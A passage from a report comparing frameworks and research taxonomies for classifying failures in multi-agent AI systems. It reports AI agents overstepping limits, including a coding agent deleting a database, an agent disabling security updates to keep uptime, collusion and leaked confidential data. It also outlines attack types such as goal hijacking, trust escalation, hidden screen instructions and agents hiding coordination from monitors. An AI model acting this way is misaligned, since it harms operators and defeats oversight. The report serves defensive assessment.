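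Adversa AI calls this a cascade because one misreading set it off. Correcting the misreading would have prevented this spiral, but a real drop in stock could start another even if both agents followed their rules exactly. A firm that files the case under ASI08 and repairs only the stock reading leaves in place the two rules that caused the spiral. Classifying the case as "emergent failure, triggered by a misreading" would direct the repair to those rules.

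### How ASI07 and ASI10 overlap with ASI08

Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* summarises ASI07 as spoofing, intercepting or manipulating messages between agents where authentication or integrity checks are weak. In their launch announcement, Sotiropoulos and colleagues illustrate ASI07 with forged messages that "misdirected entire clusters", but ASI08 also describes this kind of fan-out. The overlap was already present in *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI*, an October 2025 draft of the ASI08 entry, where Henderson and Nagpal listed both the poisoning of communication between agents and supply chain contamination among the common examples of cascades.

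An assessor can tell the two entries apart by asking separately whether the channel was secure and whether the failure spread. If an attacker forges a message and one agent leaks a file as a result, only ASI07 applies. If a genuine agent unintentionally sends wrong information over a secure channel and five others act on it, only ASI08 applies. Both apply if a forged message misdirects a whole group of agents.

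These categories should be kept apart because they call for different defences. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), a review of security frameworks, lists typed contracts, schema validation, digital signatures and protection against replayed messages as the controls for ASI07. A signature proves which agent sent a message and that nobody has altered it, but not that the message is true. If one of a retailer's refund agents misread a policy, signing every message between the agents wouldn't stop the error from spreading.

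ASI10 overlaps with ASI08 in a different way. According to the security company Snyk, the entry is about the loss of control after an agent begins to drift, whatever intrusion or error started the drift. Like ASI08, it describes what follows the initial cause. Sotiropoulos's definition includes agents that collude or copy themselves, which would make the failure systemic, but the slide's example is a single coding agent that deleted a company's database. ASI10 therefore includes both local and systemic failures, and a reader can't tell from the code alone which kind occurred.

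Several other entries also involve spread. Sotiropoulos defines ASI03 partly by credentials that pass from one agent to another, ASI04 by malicious logic that external components pass on, and ASI06 by false knowledge that can carry over between sessions or agents. Counting only ASI08 would miss some of these cases unless assessors also assign ASI08 whenever a fault spreads.

The entries in OWASP's list often overlap in use. The Registry's compilers, who allow multiple codes per incident by design, assigned 964 codes to the 451 incidents within the list's scope, an average of 2.14 per incident. They gave more than one code to 350 of these incidents (78%). A chart of OWASP codes therefore cannot be read as a chart of separate incidents, and an organisation that allows only one code per incident will lose information in most cases.

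### The joint guidance of six cyber security agencies

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies published guidance that sorts the risks of AI agents into five groups and illustrates each with an invented scenario.

- Privilege risks arise from what an agent may access. They include excessive permissions, stolen credentials and impersonation. The scenario is the procurement agent whose broad access an attacker gained through a minor tool.
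- Design and configuration risks arise from insecure choices in building and setting up the system, such as checking permissions only at start-up. In the scenario, an attacker compromises a scheduling component in a customer-support agent, and the agent keeps relying on permissions it stored earlier. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.
- Behaviour risks arise from what the agent does with its access. An agent with the goal of maximising a server's uptime might disable security updates because they require a restart.
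- Structural risks arise from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world.
- Accountability risks arise when nobody can reconstruct what happened. If planning, retrieval and execution agents each contribute to a wrongly approved payment, incomplete logs may hide which of them caused the error.

Each group therefore covers one type of weakness. This helps an organisation decide which team should act. For instance, access managers can handle the privilege risks and system architects the structural ones.

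The agencies illustrate structural risk with the orchestration flaw from the previous section. Their scenario shows how one small flaw can damage all three properties that security teams protect. Availability suffers first, as the system runs short of resources, then integrity, as false output spreads. Confidentiality suffers last, when a malicious tool exploits the agents' trust in each other to reach sensitive stored data. A team that monitored only for data theft would not notice the problem until this last stage.

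The agencies do not confine systemic failures to their "structural" group. Spread between agents also appears under privilege risks, where the agencies warn that an attacker who compromises one agent may reach any agent that trusts it completely. They also warn against sharing one secret key among several agents, and the theft of such a key could cause a common-cause failure. The customer-support scenario, which is a cascade, falls under design and configuration. Under behaviour risks, the agencies write that interactions between agents can develop in ways that lead to instability, which is the closest the five groups come to emergent failure.

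The structural group includes many problems that can stay local. An eavesdropper may read one message between two agents without causing either to malfunction. A single agent may pick an unreliable tool because its description is persuasive, or connect to a malicious tool with almost the same name as a legitimate one. The agencies class these problems as structural because they involve a connection. An organisation that used its count of structural risks as a count of systemic ones would include them and leave out the procurement agent.

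### Microsoft's taxonomy of failure modes

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, published its taxonomy in April 2025. The team started with failures from its own tests, had other groups at the company vet the list, and then interviewed people outside the company who build agents. Microsoft divides the failure modes in two ways.

One division separates security failures from safety failures. A security failure causes a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity, for example when an attacker changes the system's goal. A safety failure affects the responsible use of AI and often harms users or society, for example when a system serves some users worse than others without being instructed to. The other division separates novel failure modes from existing ones. Novel failure modes occur only in AI systems with agents. Existing ones, such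 as bias and hallucination (confident false output), also occur without agents but become more likely or more harmful with them.

Neither division separates local failures from systemic ones. Microsoft's example of a novel failure occurs in the communication between agents, but the first version also counted the compromise of a single agent as novel. Hallucination is an existing failure mode whether it misleads one customer or passes through ten agents and causes a warehouse to close. The novelty division was useful in 2025 for a security team that already had defences for chatbots and wanted to know what else it needed, but it helps less with an incident that has already happened.

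The second version, from June 2026, draws on twelve months of attacks on working agent systems. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* also gives three outside reasons for the revision. Open-source agent frameworks such as OpenClaw had spread quickly, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had become the usual way to connect models to tools and had accumulated many vulnerabilities, and companies had begun to deploy agents that operate ordinary screens and menus. The update adds seven failure modes:

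1. In agentic supply chain compromise, a third-party component contains natural-language instructions that alter the agent's behaviour, so scanning it for malicious code may find nothing.
2. In goal hijacking, instructions that seem to serve the task redirect the agent's final goal without taking over the whole agent.
3. In inter-agent trust escalation, a compromised agent claims a false identity or false permissions, and the agent coordinating the work believes it.
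4. In a visual attack on a computer-use agent, the screen contains instructions that people don't notice, such as text too small to read.
5. In session context contamination, an attacker introduces information early in a session that biases later steps, although no single step looks wrong.
6. In MCP or plugin abuse, an attacker exploits the protocol that connects agents to tools, for example by having a malicious server override the behaviour of a trusted one.
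7. In capability or architecture disclosure, an agent reveals its tools, instructions or approval rules, which helps an attacker plan the next step.

Only inter-agent trust escalation requires at least two agents by definition. Microsoft compares it to the "confused deputy" problem in older software, where a program with high privileges does something on behalf of a user who lacks them. Here, ordinary language causes the confusion. The remedy is for the coordinating agent to verify identity cryptographically and to grant no extra permissions based on a claim. This protects against a compromised agent that lies about its role, but an uncompromised agent that passes on false information would still pass the check because it reports its role truthfully.

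Supply chain compromise could cause a common-cause failure if many organisations install the same component. Session context contamination spreads from earlier steps to later ones within a session, so it can remain a local failure. The seven additions therefore cover three kinds of spread: between agents, across customers of one supplier, and over time. Microsoft's testers defeated human approval steps more consistently than any other safeguard, so a design that relies on a person to stop a cascade needs testing too.

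Microsoft describes the taxonomy as a threat modelling tool, not a compliance checklist. For each failure mode, Microsoft wants builders to ask whether the failure can occur in their system, under what conditions, and whether any control would detect or prevent it.

### NIST's three sources of risk and its planned overlays

NIST has not yet published a taxonomy of agent failures, but two of its projects show how it divides the subject. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked companies and researchers for comments on agent security. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) sets aside ordinary software flaws and concentrates on risks that come from the model inside the agent. It names three sources:

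- attackers who feed the model harmful data, either in training or in use;
- models with backdoors, meaning hidden behaviours that someone has planted deliberately;
- models that nobody has compromised but that still threaten confidentiality, availability or integrity, for instance by meeting the letter of a goal and defeating its purpose.

Including uncompromised models is useful because lists of attacks tend to leave out accidents. But all three sources lie in or around a single model. In the misbooked flight case, nobody attacked either agent or planted a backdoor, and each model handled the text it received reasonably. An assessor could force the case into the group for uncompromised models, but that would again focus attention on one of the two agents rather than on the free-text handoff.

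In one question, NIST asked respondents to describe threats that affect multi-agent systems but not single agents. In part of another, it asked about managing interactions with other agent systems. Neither question is among the nine that NIST told respondents with limited time to answer first, so the responses may contain less about multi-agent systems than about single agents.

The second project, a set of control overlays that NIST is preparing for AI systems, comes closer to separating single agents from groups. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay adapts SP 800-53, the agency's general catalogue of security and privacy controls, to a particular technology. This involves selecting the relevant controls, modifying them where the risks differ, adding guidance and filling in values that the catalogue leaves open. NIST has proposed five overlays, including one for single-agent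 systems and another for multi-agent systems.

However, this division classifies systems rather than failures. A multi-agent system can have a local failure, as when one of the retailer's twelve refund agents misread the policy once. A common-cause failure can affect 300 companies that each run a single agent and would each have consulted the single-agent overlay. NIST also describes multi-agent systems as "working in concert" and operating cooperatively. The pricing agents of two rival retailers do neither, so an overlay that kept to this description might not cover the interaction that drove up the price.

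Organisations cannot use either agent overlay yet. NIST had planned to issue a public draft for its first use case early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. By late October 2026, it had released an annotated outline for predictive AI, which forecasts outcomes from past data, but the single-agent and multi-agent overlays were still listed as proposed use cases. On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS), after an executive order told US departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The new name doesn't restrict the project to systems that surpass people. Older documents keep the old name, so a search for the overlays should include both names.

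### MITRE ATLAS and MAESTRO

MITRE ATLAS grew out of a project that Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organisations began in 2020 to record attacks on machine learning systems. It classifies attacks by the attacker's behaviour, using tactics, which are what the attacker wants to achieve at a given stage, and techniques, which are ways of achieving it. Trend Micro's *Rogue AI Part 4* contrasts this with OWASP's approach, which starts from vulnerabilities and their mitigations.

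A cascade has no single place in such a scheme, because it usually spans several stages of an attack. In their draft of ASI08, Henderson and Nagpal linked cascades to four ATLAS techniques. Direct prompt injection, in which an attacker gives the model malicious instructions, could start a cascade. Indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions arrive in other content, could carry it from one agent to the next. They matched denial of service to cascades that exhaust resources, and exfiltration to data that leaks across agents. The mapping helps a team trace how a deliberate cascade might unfold, but it is of little use for an accidental one, which has no attacker's tactics to record.

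MAESTRO is a method of threat modelling, or working out in advance what could go wrong with a system. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published it in February 2025, and OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative uses it for architectural threat modelling. MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model to the wider ecosystem of agents. Analysts then look for threats both within and across layers.

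MAESTRO's analysis focuses more on how faults spread than that of the other frameworks compared here, because an analyst who has mapped the layers can trace a fault from one to another. But crossing layers is not the same as spreading between agents. A corrupted model that causes one agent to delete a file is a local failure even though it crosses several layers, while a failure in which two pricing agents drive up a price can stay within the ecosystem layer. The analyst therefore still has to mark on the diagram which components belong to which agent and who operates them.

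### Does any framework divide failures into local and systemic?

None of these frameworks uses local versus systemic as its main division. The table shows what each uses instead.

| Framework | Sorting principle | Place of systemic failures | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Prominent security risks, mostly by origin | Cascades in ASI08, with overlap in ASI03, ASI04, ASI06, ASI07 and ASI10; no entry for common-cause or emergent failures | None |
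| Joint guidance of six agencies | Type of weakness | Mainly structural risks, but also privilege, design and behaviour risks | None; recommendations |
| Microsoft's taxonomy | Safety or security; novel or existing | Scattered; inter-agent trust escalation is the clearest case | None; company guidance |
| NIST's request for information | Source of risk in the model | A separate question on multi-agent systems | None; a request for comments |
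| NIST's planned overlays | Type of AI system | Probably the multi-agent overlay, though common-cause failures can affect single agents | None yet; planned as optional guidance |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' tactics and techniques | Spread over several techniques; no place for accidents | None |
| MAESTRO | Layers of the system's architecture | Threats that cross layers, and the ecosystem layer | None |

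Reid and colleagues come closer than the others to classifying failures as local or systemic. In one cluster of their failure modes, they contrast the isolated error that a wrong output causes in a single-agent system with the cascading reliability failure that occurs when another agent accepts the wrong output as valid. They apply this contrast to only one kind of failure, not to the whole scheme.

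The missing division between local and systemic failures may do little harm when the frameworks are used as lists of weaknesses, because defenders mostly need to know what to fix, which is often the origin. A retailer that stops agents from writing unchecked notes to a shared memory prevents both the local version of the refund error and the cascade. The omission is more of a problem once a failure has occurred, because the origin doesn't show whether the retailer has to correct one refund or search the records of all twelve agents.

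A framework's categories therefore do not map directly onto "local" and "systemic". An auditor who reads "structural risk" or "ASI10" in a report still has to check how many agents failed and what passed between them.

### Which framework to choose for which task

For threat modelling, OWASP's list is the easiest starting point, and the six agencies recommend OWASP's material and MITRE ATLAS for this purpose. The list's main limitation is that it includes only the ten most prominent risks. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) argues that such a list covers little of a system's life cycle and prevents a comprehensive view of threats. A team can compensate by first diagramming the system's agents, tools, memories and suppliers, using MAESTRO's layers as a guide, and then asking Microsoft's questions about conditions and controls for each OWASP entry.

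ASI08 is most useful in this exercise as a question to repeat after every other entry. If the retailer's team decides that someone could plant a false note in the refund agents' memory, it should then ask which agents read that memory, what they would do with the note and who would notice. The list has no entry for two other questions, so the team also has to ask which agents would fail together if a supplier made an honest mistake, and what happens when agents inside and outside the company keep reacting to each other while following their instructions. ATLAS is worth adding where a deliberate attack is the main concern.

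OWASP's codes are a reasonable choice for recording incidents because outside catalogues already use them, so records can be compared. The Registry's method is a good model. Its compilers store the dominant code first, permit others, and publish the evidence that each code requires. They also explicitly mark incidents outside the scope of OWASP's list, so that a blank field can't be mistaken for an oversight. The record should also include the system boundary and one of the four labels for the path: local, cascade, common-cause or emergent.

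The false note in the refund agents' shared memory shows why the definitions need to be recorded too. ASI08 clearly applies, but ASI06 may not. Sotiropoulos defines memory poisoning as something adversaries do, while Microsoft's one-line summary mentions only corrupting stored context, so two careful assessors could enter different codes for the same incident. If they record the path separately as a cascade, the disagreement would not affect the count of systemic failures.

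The joint guidance is currently the most practical of these documents for selecting controls. The agencies arrange their recommendations by stage (design, development, deployment and operation) and state which ones apply to developers, vendors or operators. Cisco's report describes OWASP's Top 10 as difficult to turn into controls, although OWASP's *Resources Library* now offers a crosswalk that links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in established frameworks. Organisations that already use SP 800-53 can start with its general controls and adopt parts of the agent overlays when NIST publishes them.

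How a failure arises or spreads should guide the choice among the agencies' recommendations. For cascades, they advise separating agents with different functions, controlling the handoffs between them and keeping unified logs of their exchanges. For a faulty update, the more relevant advice is to approve specific tool versions and keep a way to return to an earlier working state. For emergent failures, they recommend simulations with several agents, which can reveal harmful interactions that testing each agent alone would miss. They also suggest having a second agent check new tasks against policy before anything runs. This can stop a cascade at the handoff, but it is a weaker safeguard when both agents share a model.

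## Research taxonomies of failures between agents

Security frameworks mostly classify weaknesses that a defender can fix. Researchers have tried to classify what goes wrong between agents, which is closer to the distinction between local and systemic failures. They have built taxonomies by reading recordings of agents at work, combining theory with known cases, analysing the risks of company deployments, and working through scenarios. The evidence for a category depends on the method. A failure found in recordings has happened at least once, while one drawn from a scenario could happen if the scenario's assumptions hold.

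### MAST: categories from recorded runs

Cemri, Pan and colleagues published the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) to explain why teams of agents often score barely better than a single agent on standard tests. They developed its categories by closely studying 150 recorded runs using grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers label what they see in the material and build categories from the labels, without starting from a hypothesis. They also assembled a dataset of more than 1,600 labelled runs from seven popular agent frameworks (software packages for building teams of agents), and built an automated judge that runs on a language model to apply the categories at that scale.

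MAST groups 14 failure modes into three categories. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes the shares below from an earlier analysis of just over 200 runs.

| Category | Failure modes | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not recognising when to stop | 41.77% |
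| Inter-agent misalignment | Restarting the conversation and losing context; failing to ask for clarification; drifting from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting inconsistently with one's own reasoning | 36.94% |
| Task verification | Stopping too early; checking incompletely or not at all; checking incorrectly | 21.30% |

The shares depend on the frameworks and tasks in the sample, so they are not failure rates for agents in general. The 37% for misalignment between agents is also not the share of systemic failures, because MAST includes cases in that category where a single agent acts against its own reasoning. MAST also counts a checker's wrong approval of a false statement under verification, even though it can start a cascade.

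### What agreement between annotators shows

A taxonomy should lead different people to the same category, so researchers often test one by having several annotators label the same runs. The usual measure for two annotators is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of labels on which the annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 94% of labels and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.44 / 0.50, or 0.88. MAST's annotators also reached a kappa of 0.88, which is high.

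An overall score can conceal a badly defined category, especially a rare one. Suppose two annotators each report a certain failure mode in 5% of runs. If they labelled at random, they would still agree on 90.5% of runs, mostly because neither would report the failure. Agreement of 95% would therefore give a kappa of only 0.47.

MAST's six experts refined the taxonomy iteratively, using studies of their own agreement. An early workshop version, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, had four annotators and 18 failure modes in four categories. Broader categories usually make agreement easier, so part of the improvement in agreement may have come from losing detail. The agreement score of 0.88 shows that people who helped to shape the definitions can apply them consistently, but newcomers may do worse.

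Researchers appear to use the same code from the MAST taxonomy for different failures. *LumiMAS* (2025), which describes a monitoring system for teams of agents, follows MAST in using code FM-2.4 for withholding information. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the code for agents that interpret the same target differently. Adding up the two papers' FM-2.4 cases would therefore combine different failures.

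Annotators can also agree perfectly on a taxonomy that omits a type of failure. *MASLab* (2025) examined incorrect outputs from AgentVerse, one of the systems it tested, running on a small open model. Between 22% and 57% of these outputs, depending on the test, failed because an agent did not produce the required format. MAST has no separate mode for this, so an annotator would probably choose "disobeying the task specification", which also covers many unrelated errors. The percentages are not typical, because *MASLab* chose AgentVerse for its unusual results and newer models follow formats better.

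### What later work found about MAST

MAST's modes mostly describe symptoms, and one fault can produce several, so a company that finds five modes in its logs may have only one fault to repair. *LumiMAS* matches malicious instructions hidden in outside content to at least five modes, including drifting from the task and ignoring another agent. It matches hallucination to at least three.

Some failures do not fit neatly into one mode. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* analyses three cases in which agents jointly estimated the probability of an event. In the first, peer criticism made the group abandon a minority view, which fits misalignment between agents. In the second, agents working in sequence produced a confident estimate without checking that earlier agents had supplied any real evidence, which fits verification. In the third, pressure to reach consensus drew the estimates towards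 the middle, and no mode fits cleanly. This gap is a problem for studying systemic failures, because each agent's adjustment may look reasonable even when the group's result is poor.

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* criticizes MAST more broadly for concentrating on design mistakes, such as ambiguous prompts and badly specified roles, and missing failures that give no visible sign. The paper treats the two kinds of failure as complementary, and one system can have both.

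MAST's specific categories make it easier to test diagnostic tools. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on teams of agents, describes a method called AEGIS that turns failure categories into errors researchers can inject. They know the correct label in advance, so they don't have to rely on annotators. A tool that recognises injected errors may still miss natural ones, which can be less distinct.

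### Recorded runs with agents that serve different people

The MAST runs came from agents working on a shared task for one user. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied agents that serve different principals, meaning the people or organisations they act for. Each agent ran in its own isolated environment with private documents and permissions, and could reach the others only by message. The researchers recorded more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, from legal work to contract negotiation, using models from 2026. They derived 20 failure modes in four categories:

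- Discovery and delegation covers agents that never contact another agent holding material they need, or that change a limit such as a price ceiling when they pass on a task.
- Grounding and consistency covers agents that act on a wrong or outdated picture of what the other side holds, and parties whose records disagree when they should match.
- Verification covers agents that rely on unchecked claims, or notice a contradiction and do nothing about it.
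- Conduct and fidelity covers agents that act against their own principal's interests or break the rules of the interaction.

Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but no agent in any run went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. In one task, an agent's browsing tool was blocked, so it concluded that it had no web access, although it could still reach the web through its command line. Other agents accepted such statements and stopped trying, so an honest mistake cascaded from one agent to others.

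Checking only the outcome can hide failures of this kind. In one dispute over a service outage, both sides filed a matching $24,000 settlement that passed all ten outcome checks. But the vendor's agent had disclosed confidential information about the cause of the outage, and it scored 4 out of 10 on conduct as a result. Shekkizhar and colleagues therefore recommend judging each agent against its own principal's instructions.

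Their taxonomy draws on many more runs than MAST's original 150, but on less human reading. Software agents did most of the tagging, and people checked the tags that mattered most. These checks can catch false tags, but they test the definitions less rigorously than independent labelling by several people would. The researchers make claims only about which failures occur and do not compare failure rates between models.

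### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory, the study of how decision-makers affect each other, to classify failures between agents, and illustrates them with cases. It sorts failures by what the agents' goals are and whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate between agents with the same goal, and conflict is a failure to cooperate between agents whose goals differ but overlap. Collusion is cooperation between agents that should compete, such as sellers in a market.

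"Conflict" has a broader meaning here than in ordinary use, covering any outcome that could have been better for at least one agent without being worse for another. In the negotiations recorded by Shekkizhar and colleagues, 73 of 175 valid agreements could have been improved in this way. Those agreements would count as conflict even though both sides signed the same contract.

Hammond and colleagues add seven risk factors that can lead to these failures:

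- Information asymmetries: agents with private information may miscoordinate, deceive each other or fail to reach a bargain.
- Network effects: a small change in the agents or their links can greatly change how the whole group behaves.
- Selection pressures: training and competition can favour agents with undesirable behaviour.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that keep adapting to each other can create feedback loops and unpredictable swings.
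- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot make credible promises may miss deals that would benefit everyone.
- Emergent agency: a group can acquire goals or capabilities that none of its members has.
- Multi-agent security: groups of agents create new weaknesses and new methods of attack.

Some of these factors include both failures and conditions that make them more likely. "Network effects", for instance, covers both errors that spread and similar agents that fail together, so a cascade and a common-cause failure would get the same label. The two rival retailers' pricing agents, which drove up a price by reacting to each other, fit "destabilising dynamics" better than "collusion" because they were not cooperating.

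One of the group's own experiments shows miscoordination in isolation. The researchers trained one language model on US driving rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules that required moving left. They then placed the two models in the same road scenes. Versions without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations (5%), while the trained pair failed in 31 of 40 (77.5%). Each model had learned a workable rule, and the failure came from combining them. Because the researchers built in the mismatch, the experiment shows that conflicting rules can cause this failure, but not how often they would do so on real roads.

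The models in that experiment are now old, and Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating. They are less optimistic about conflict and collusion, where more capable agents may pursue harmful incentives more effectively.

### The Gradient Institute's failure modes

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues wrote *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) for organisations that need to assess a deployment before or while they run it. They assume that one organisation controls every agent and focus on unreliable models rather than deceptive ones. Their six failure modes match fairly well with the labels for how a failure arises or spreads.

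| Failure mode | What happens | Nearest label |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | One agent's errors spread and grow across the network | Cascade |
| Inter-agent communication failures | Agents misread messages, lose information or talk in circles | Cascade or emergent |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs | Common-cause |
| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce each other's errors and reach a false consensus | Usually cascade |
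| Deficient theory of mind | An agent makes wrong assumptions about what another knows, wants or will do | Often emergent |
| Mixed motive dynamics | Agents pursue individually sensible goals and get a worse collective result | Emergent |

Mixed motives can arise even inside one company. Adversa AI's pricing and inventory agents each had their own reasonable goal, but together they pushed up a price and cut orders.

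The 2025 report leaves each organisation to judge how severe each failure mode is, but it gives ways to investigate each one, including simulation, records from real use and deliberate attacks by testers. It also warns that a test may not measure what it is meant to measure, and recommends comparing several kinds of evidence while gradually exposing the system to more real conditions.

In their August 2026 report, Reid and colleagues extend the analysis to agents that cross organisational boundaries. Where several organisations share rules, new failures come from misaligned incentives. In open environments without a central authority, failures can appear across whole populations of agents. The concerns they name include:

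- agents that hide their coordination from monitors inside ordinary-looking messages;
- communication that drifts until people can no longer follow it;
- human oversight that becomes overloaded before anyone can intervene;
- populations of agents that copy themselves, take over shared infrastructure or gain collective abilities that nobody approved.

The new risks add to the earlier ones, so a company that joins an agent marketplace still has to consider monoculture collapse among its own agents. The 2026 report is a selection weighted by current evidence, not a complete catalogue, so a failure it omits could still occur.

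### Risks worked out from scenarios

Darius and colleagues, whose definition of "systemic" requires serious effects beyond the agents themselves, reviewed published experiments and wrote two detailed scenarios, one about electricity grids and one about welfare services. They identified 17 risks and grouped them into seven categories:

| Category | Risks |
|---|---|
| Communication | Inadequate communication; oversensitivity to changes in behaviour; uncontrollable communication |
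| Start-up | Early errors that spread and become entrenched |
| Limit (where the system settles over time) | Declining quality; overly strong coupling; herding; individual adaptation that reinforces a bad pattern |
| Exit | Agents that lose trust and leave |
| Coalition-building | Echo chambers; power imbalance; tacit collusion |
| Resource management | Misuse of shared resources; discriminatory allocation |
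| Complexification | Unpredictable evolution; lack of system-level safety; chaotic behaviour |

They also devised a diagram notation called Agentology. Its structure diagrams use different symbols for predictable software, probabilistic AI agents and people, and different lines for sending information, two-way communication and coordination through a shared environment. Its process diagrams put individual actions at the bottom and their collective effect at the top. Solid arrows show the order of events, and dashed arrows show feedback.

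The grid scenario on herding shows how the process diagrams work. Trading agents buy and sell electricity automatically and scan the news for signals.

1. A favourable forecast for renewable energy pushes a measure of market sentiment past a threshold.
2. Several agents treat this as a signal to buy, and the price rises slightly.
3. Other agents and human traders, who follow price trends, buy as well.
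4. The trade press reports the rise, which improves sentiment and starts the cycle again.

In the diagram, these four steps sit on the lower level, and an arrow leads up from them to "herding". The rising price then feeds into the next round of decisions. Because every part of the loop pushes in the same direction, the price stops reflecting supply and demand until profit-taking or a shock, such as a power plant outage, makes it crash. This is an emergent failure if no agent has broken its instructions. But if all the agents bought because the same news-reading tool misread the forecast, it would start as a common-cause failure, and correcting the tool might stop it.

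Darius and colleagues argue that even a short period of imitation could cause damage, and cite evidence of herding among participants in energy markets during past crises. They do not claim that real trading agents would follow a trend indefinitely. An assessor can use their notation to see where to look for feedback, but cannot calculate from a diagram whether a crash will occur, because the notation has no formal semantics.

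### One failure in four taxonomies

Suppose a company's sales agent, set up in London, tells its warehouse agent, set up in New York, to deliver an order on 03/04. The sales agent means 3 April, but the warehouse agent reads the date as 4 March and ships the goods a month early. Each agent follows the date format in its own instructions, so the failure is emergent. The lasting fix is to have both agents use the same date format.

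| Taxonomy | Best fit | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| MAST | Inter-agent misalignment, as a failure to ask for clarification | An annotator might blame the system design, because nobody specified a common format |
| Hammond and colleagues | Miscoordination, with information asymmetry as a risk factor | If the agents served firms with different interests, it could be conflict |
| Gradient Institute (2025) | Deficient theory of mind | An assessor who focuses on the misread message would choose a communication failure |
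| Darius and colleagues | Inadequate communication | One early delivery is too small to count as systemic, so it may fall outside the taxonomy |

The four classifications are compatible because they describe different aspects of the event. MAST identifies a missing step in the conversation, Hammond's group describes the relationship between the agents' goals, and the Gradient Institute describes what one agent wrongly assumed about the other. The failure is emergent because both agents followed their instructions, but none of the four records this.

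MAST's classification of the example also depends heavily on hindsight. The warehouse agent had no obvious reason to ask a question, since 03/04 is a valid date in New York. If the two agents belonged to different companies, Shekkizhar and colleagues' "grounding and consistency" category would fit better, because it covers records that disagree even when neither agent could have been expected to notice.

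### Coverage, overlap and ease of testing

MAST is the easiest of the four to apply to a log, because most of its modes describe something a reader can see, such as a repeated step. Its coverage is narrow, with no category for many copies of one model failing together at separate companies, since each run records only one team. Hammond and colleagues cover far more situations, but an assessor must know what each agent was trying to achieve, and logs may not show that. For example, an agent that withholds a price could be negotiating loyally or committing sabotage, depending on whom it serves.

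The Gradient Institute's 2025 list has the clearest categories for cascades, common-cause failures and emergent failures, and it includes testing methods. Its failure modes still overlap. For example, when agents adopt another agent's false statement, an assessor could reasonably record a cascading reliability failure, conformity bias or both. Darius and colleagues cover harm to society most broadly, but their categories are the least distinct. Their category "Lack of system-level safety" covers any harm from a system of individually safe agents, which would include many cases of herding and collusion.

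MAST, together with a separate label for how the failure arose or spread, is therefore a reasonable starting point for classifying a failure that has already happened inside one company. The taxonomy by Shekkizhar and colleagues is better suited to exchanges between companies. The Gradient Institute's list is more useful for planning tests before deployment, and the two broader taxonomies can help a team or regulator think of dangers that have not yet appeared in any log.

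### Which categories rest on observed failures?

The best direct evidence is of ordinary breakdowns in teamwork between agents. Researchers found all of MAST's modes in recorded runs, along with the failures to contact, check and reconcile that Shekkizhar and colleagues describe. Nearly all of these runs took place in tests, so they are better evidence of how agents can fail than of which failures are most common in companies.

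Researchers have produced several other categories of failure in experiments designed to allow them, including miscoordination in the driving study. For misuse of shared resources, Darius and colleagues cite a simulation with 15 language models in which even the best model sustained the resource in fewer than 54% of runs. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figure is a poor guide to current agents.

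Studies of collusion have produced conflicting results. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that some models colluded in almost every market when instructions encouraged it, but none did otherwise. In the *Institutional AI* experiment described earlier, half of the runs without special governance ended in severe collusion. The two studies used different markets, so collusion may depend heavily on the setting, and results from one market are weak evidence about another.

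Some categories have real-world precedents in simpler software. Hammond and colleagues illustrate destabilising dynamics with the 2010 Flash Crash, in which automated trading contributed to a sudden fall in US share prices. Their example of collusion is pricing algorithms in the German petrol market. These cases show that interacting programs can cause such harm outside a laboratory, but agents based on language models may behave differently because they can interpret news, exchange messages and change their plans.

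The evidence is least direct for harm to whole societies. Darius and colleagues describe a welfare scenario in which agents gradually create an unofficial system of social scoring. They extrapolate from documented failures of simpler government algorithms, such as the Dutch fraud-detection system SyRI, and know of no welfare service that yet uses such interacting agents. An assessor can use the scenario to decide what to monitor, but not as evidence that agents have behaved this way.

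## How faults spread, and how to estimate their reach

Naming a failure doesn't show how large it could become. A false statement affects only the agents that receive and accept it, while a flaw in a model can affect every agent that runs on it. Two short calculations give a first estimate of each fault's reach, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 show how reliable those estimates are.

### Four ways a fault spreads

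In a cascade, an error often travels as an ordinary statement. One agent writes something false in a message or shared file, and the software adds that text to another agent's input. The second agent takes it as fact and passes on work based on it. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as affected if its output states the falsehood or if its conclusion would not hold without it. A search for the original wording will miss agents that rely on the falsehood without repeating it.

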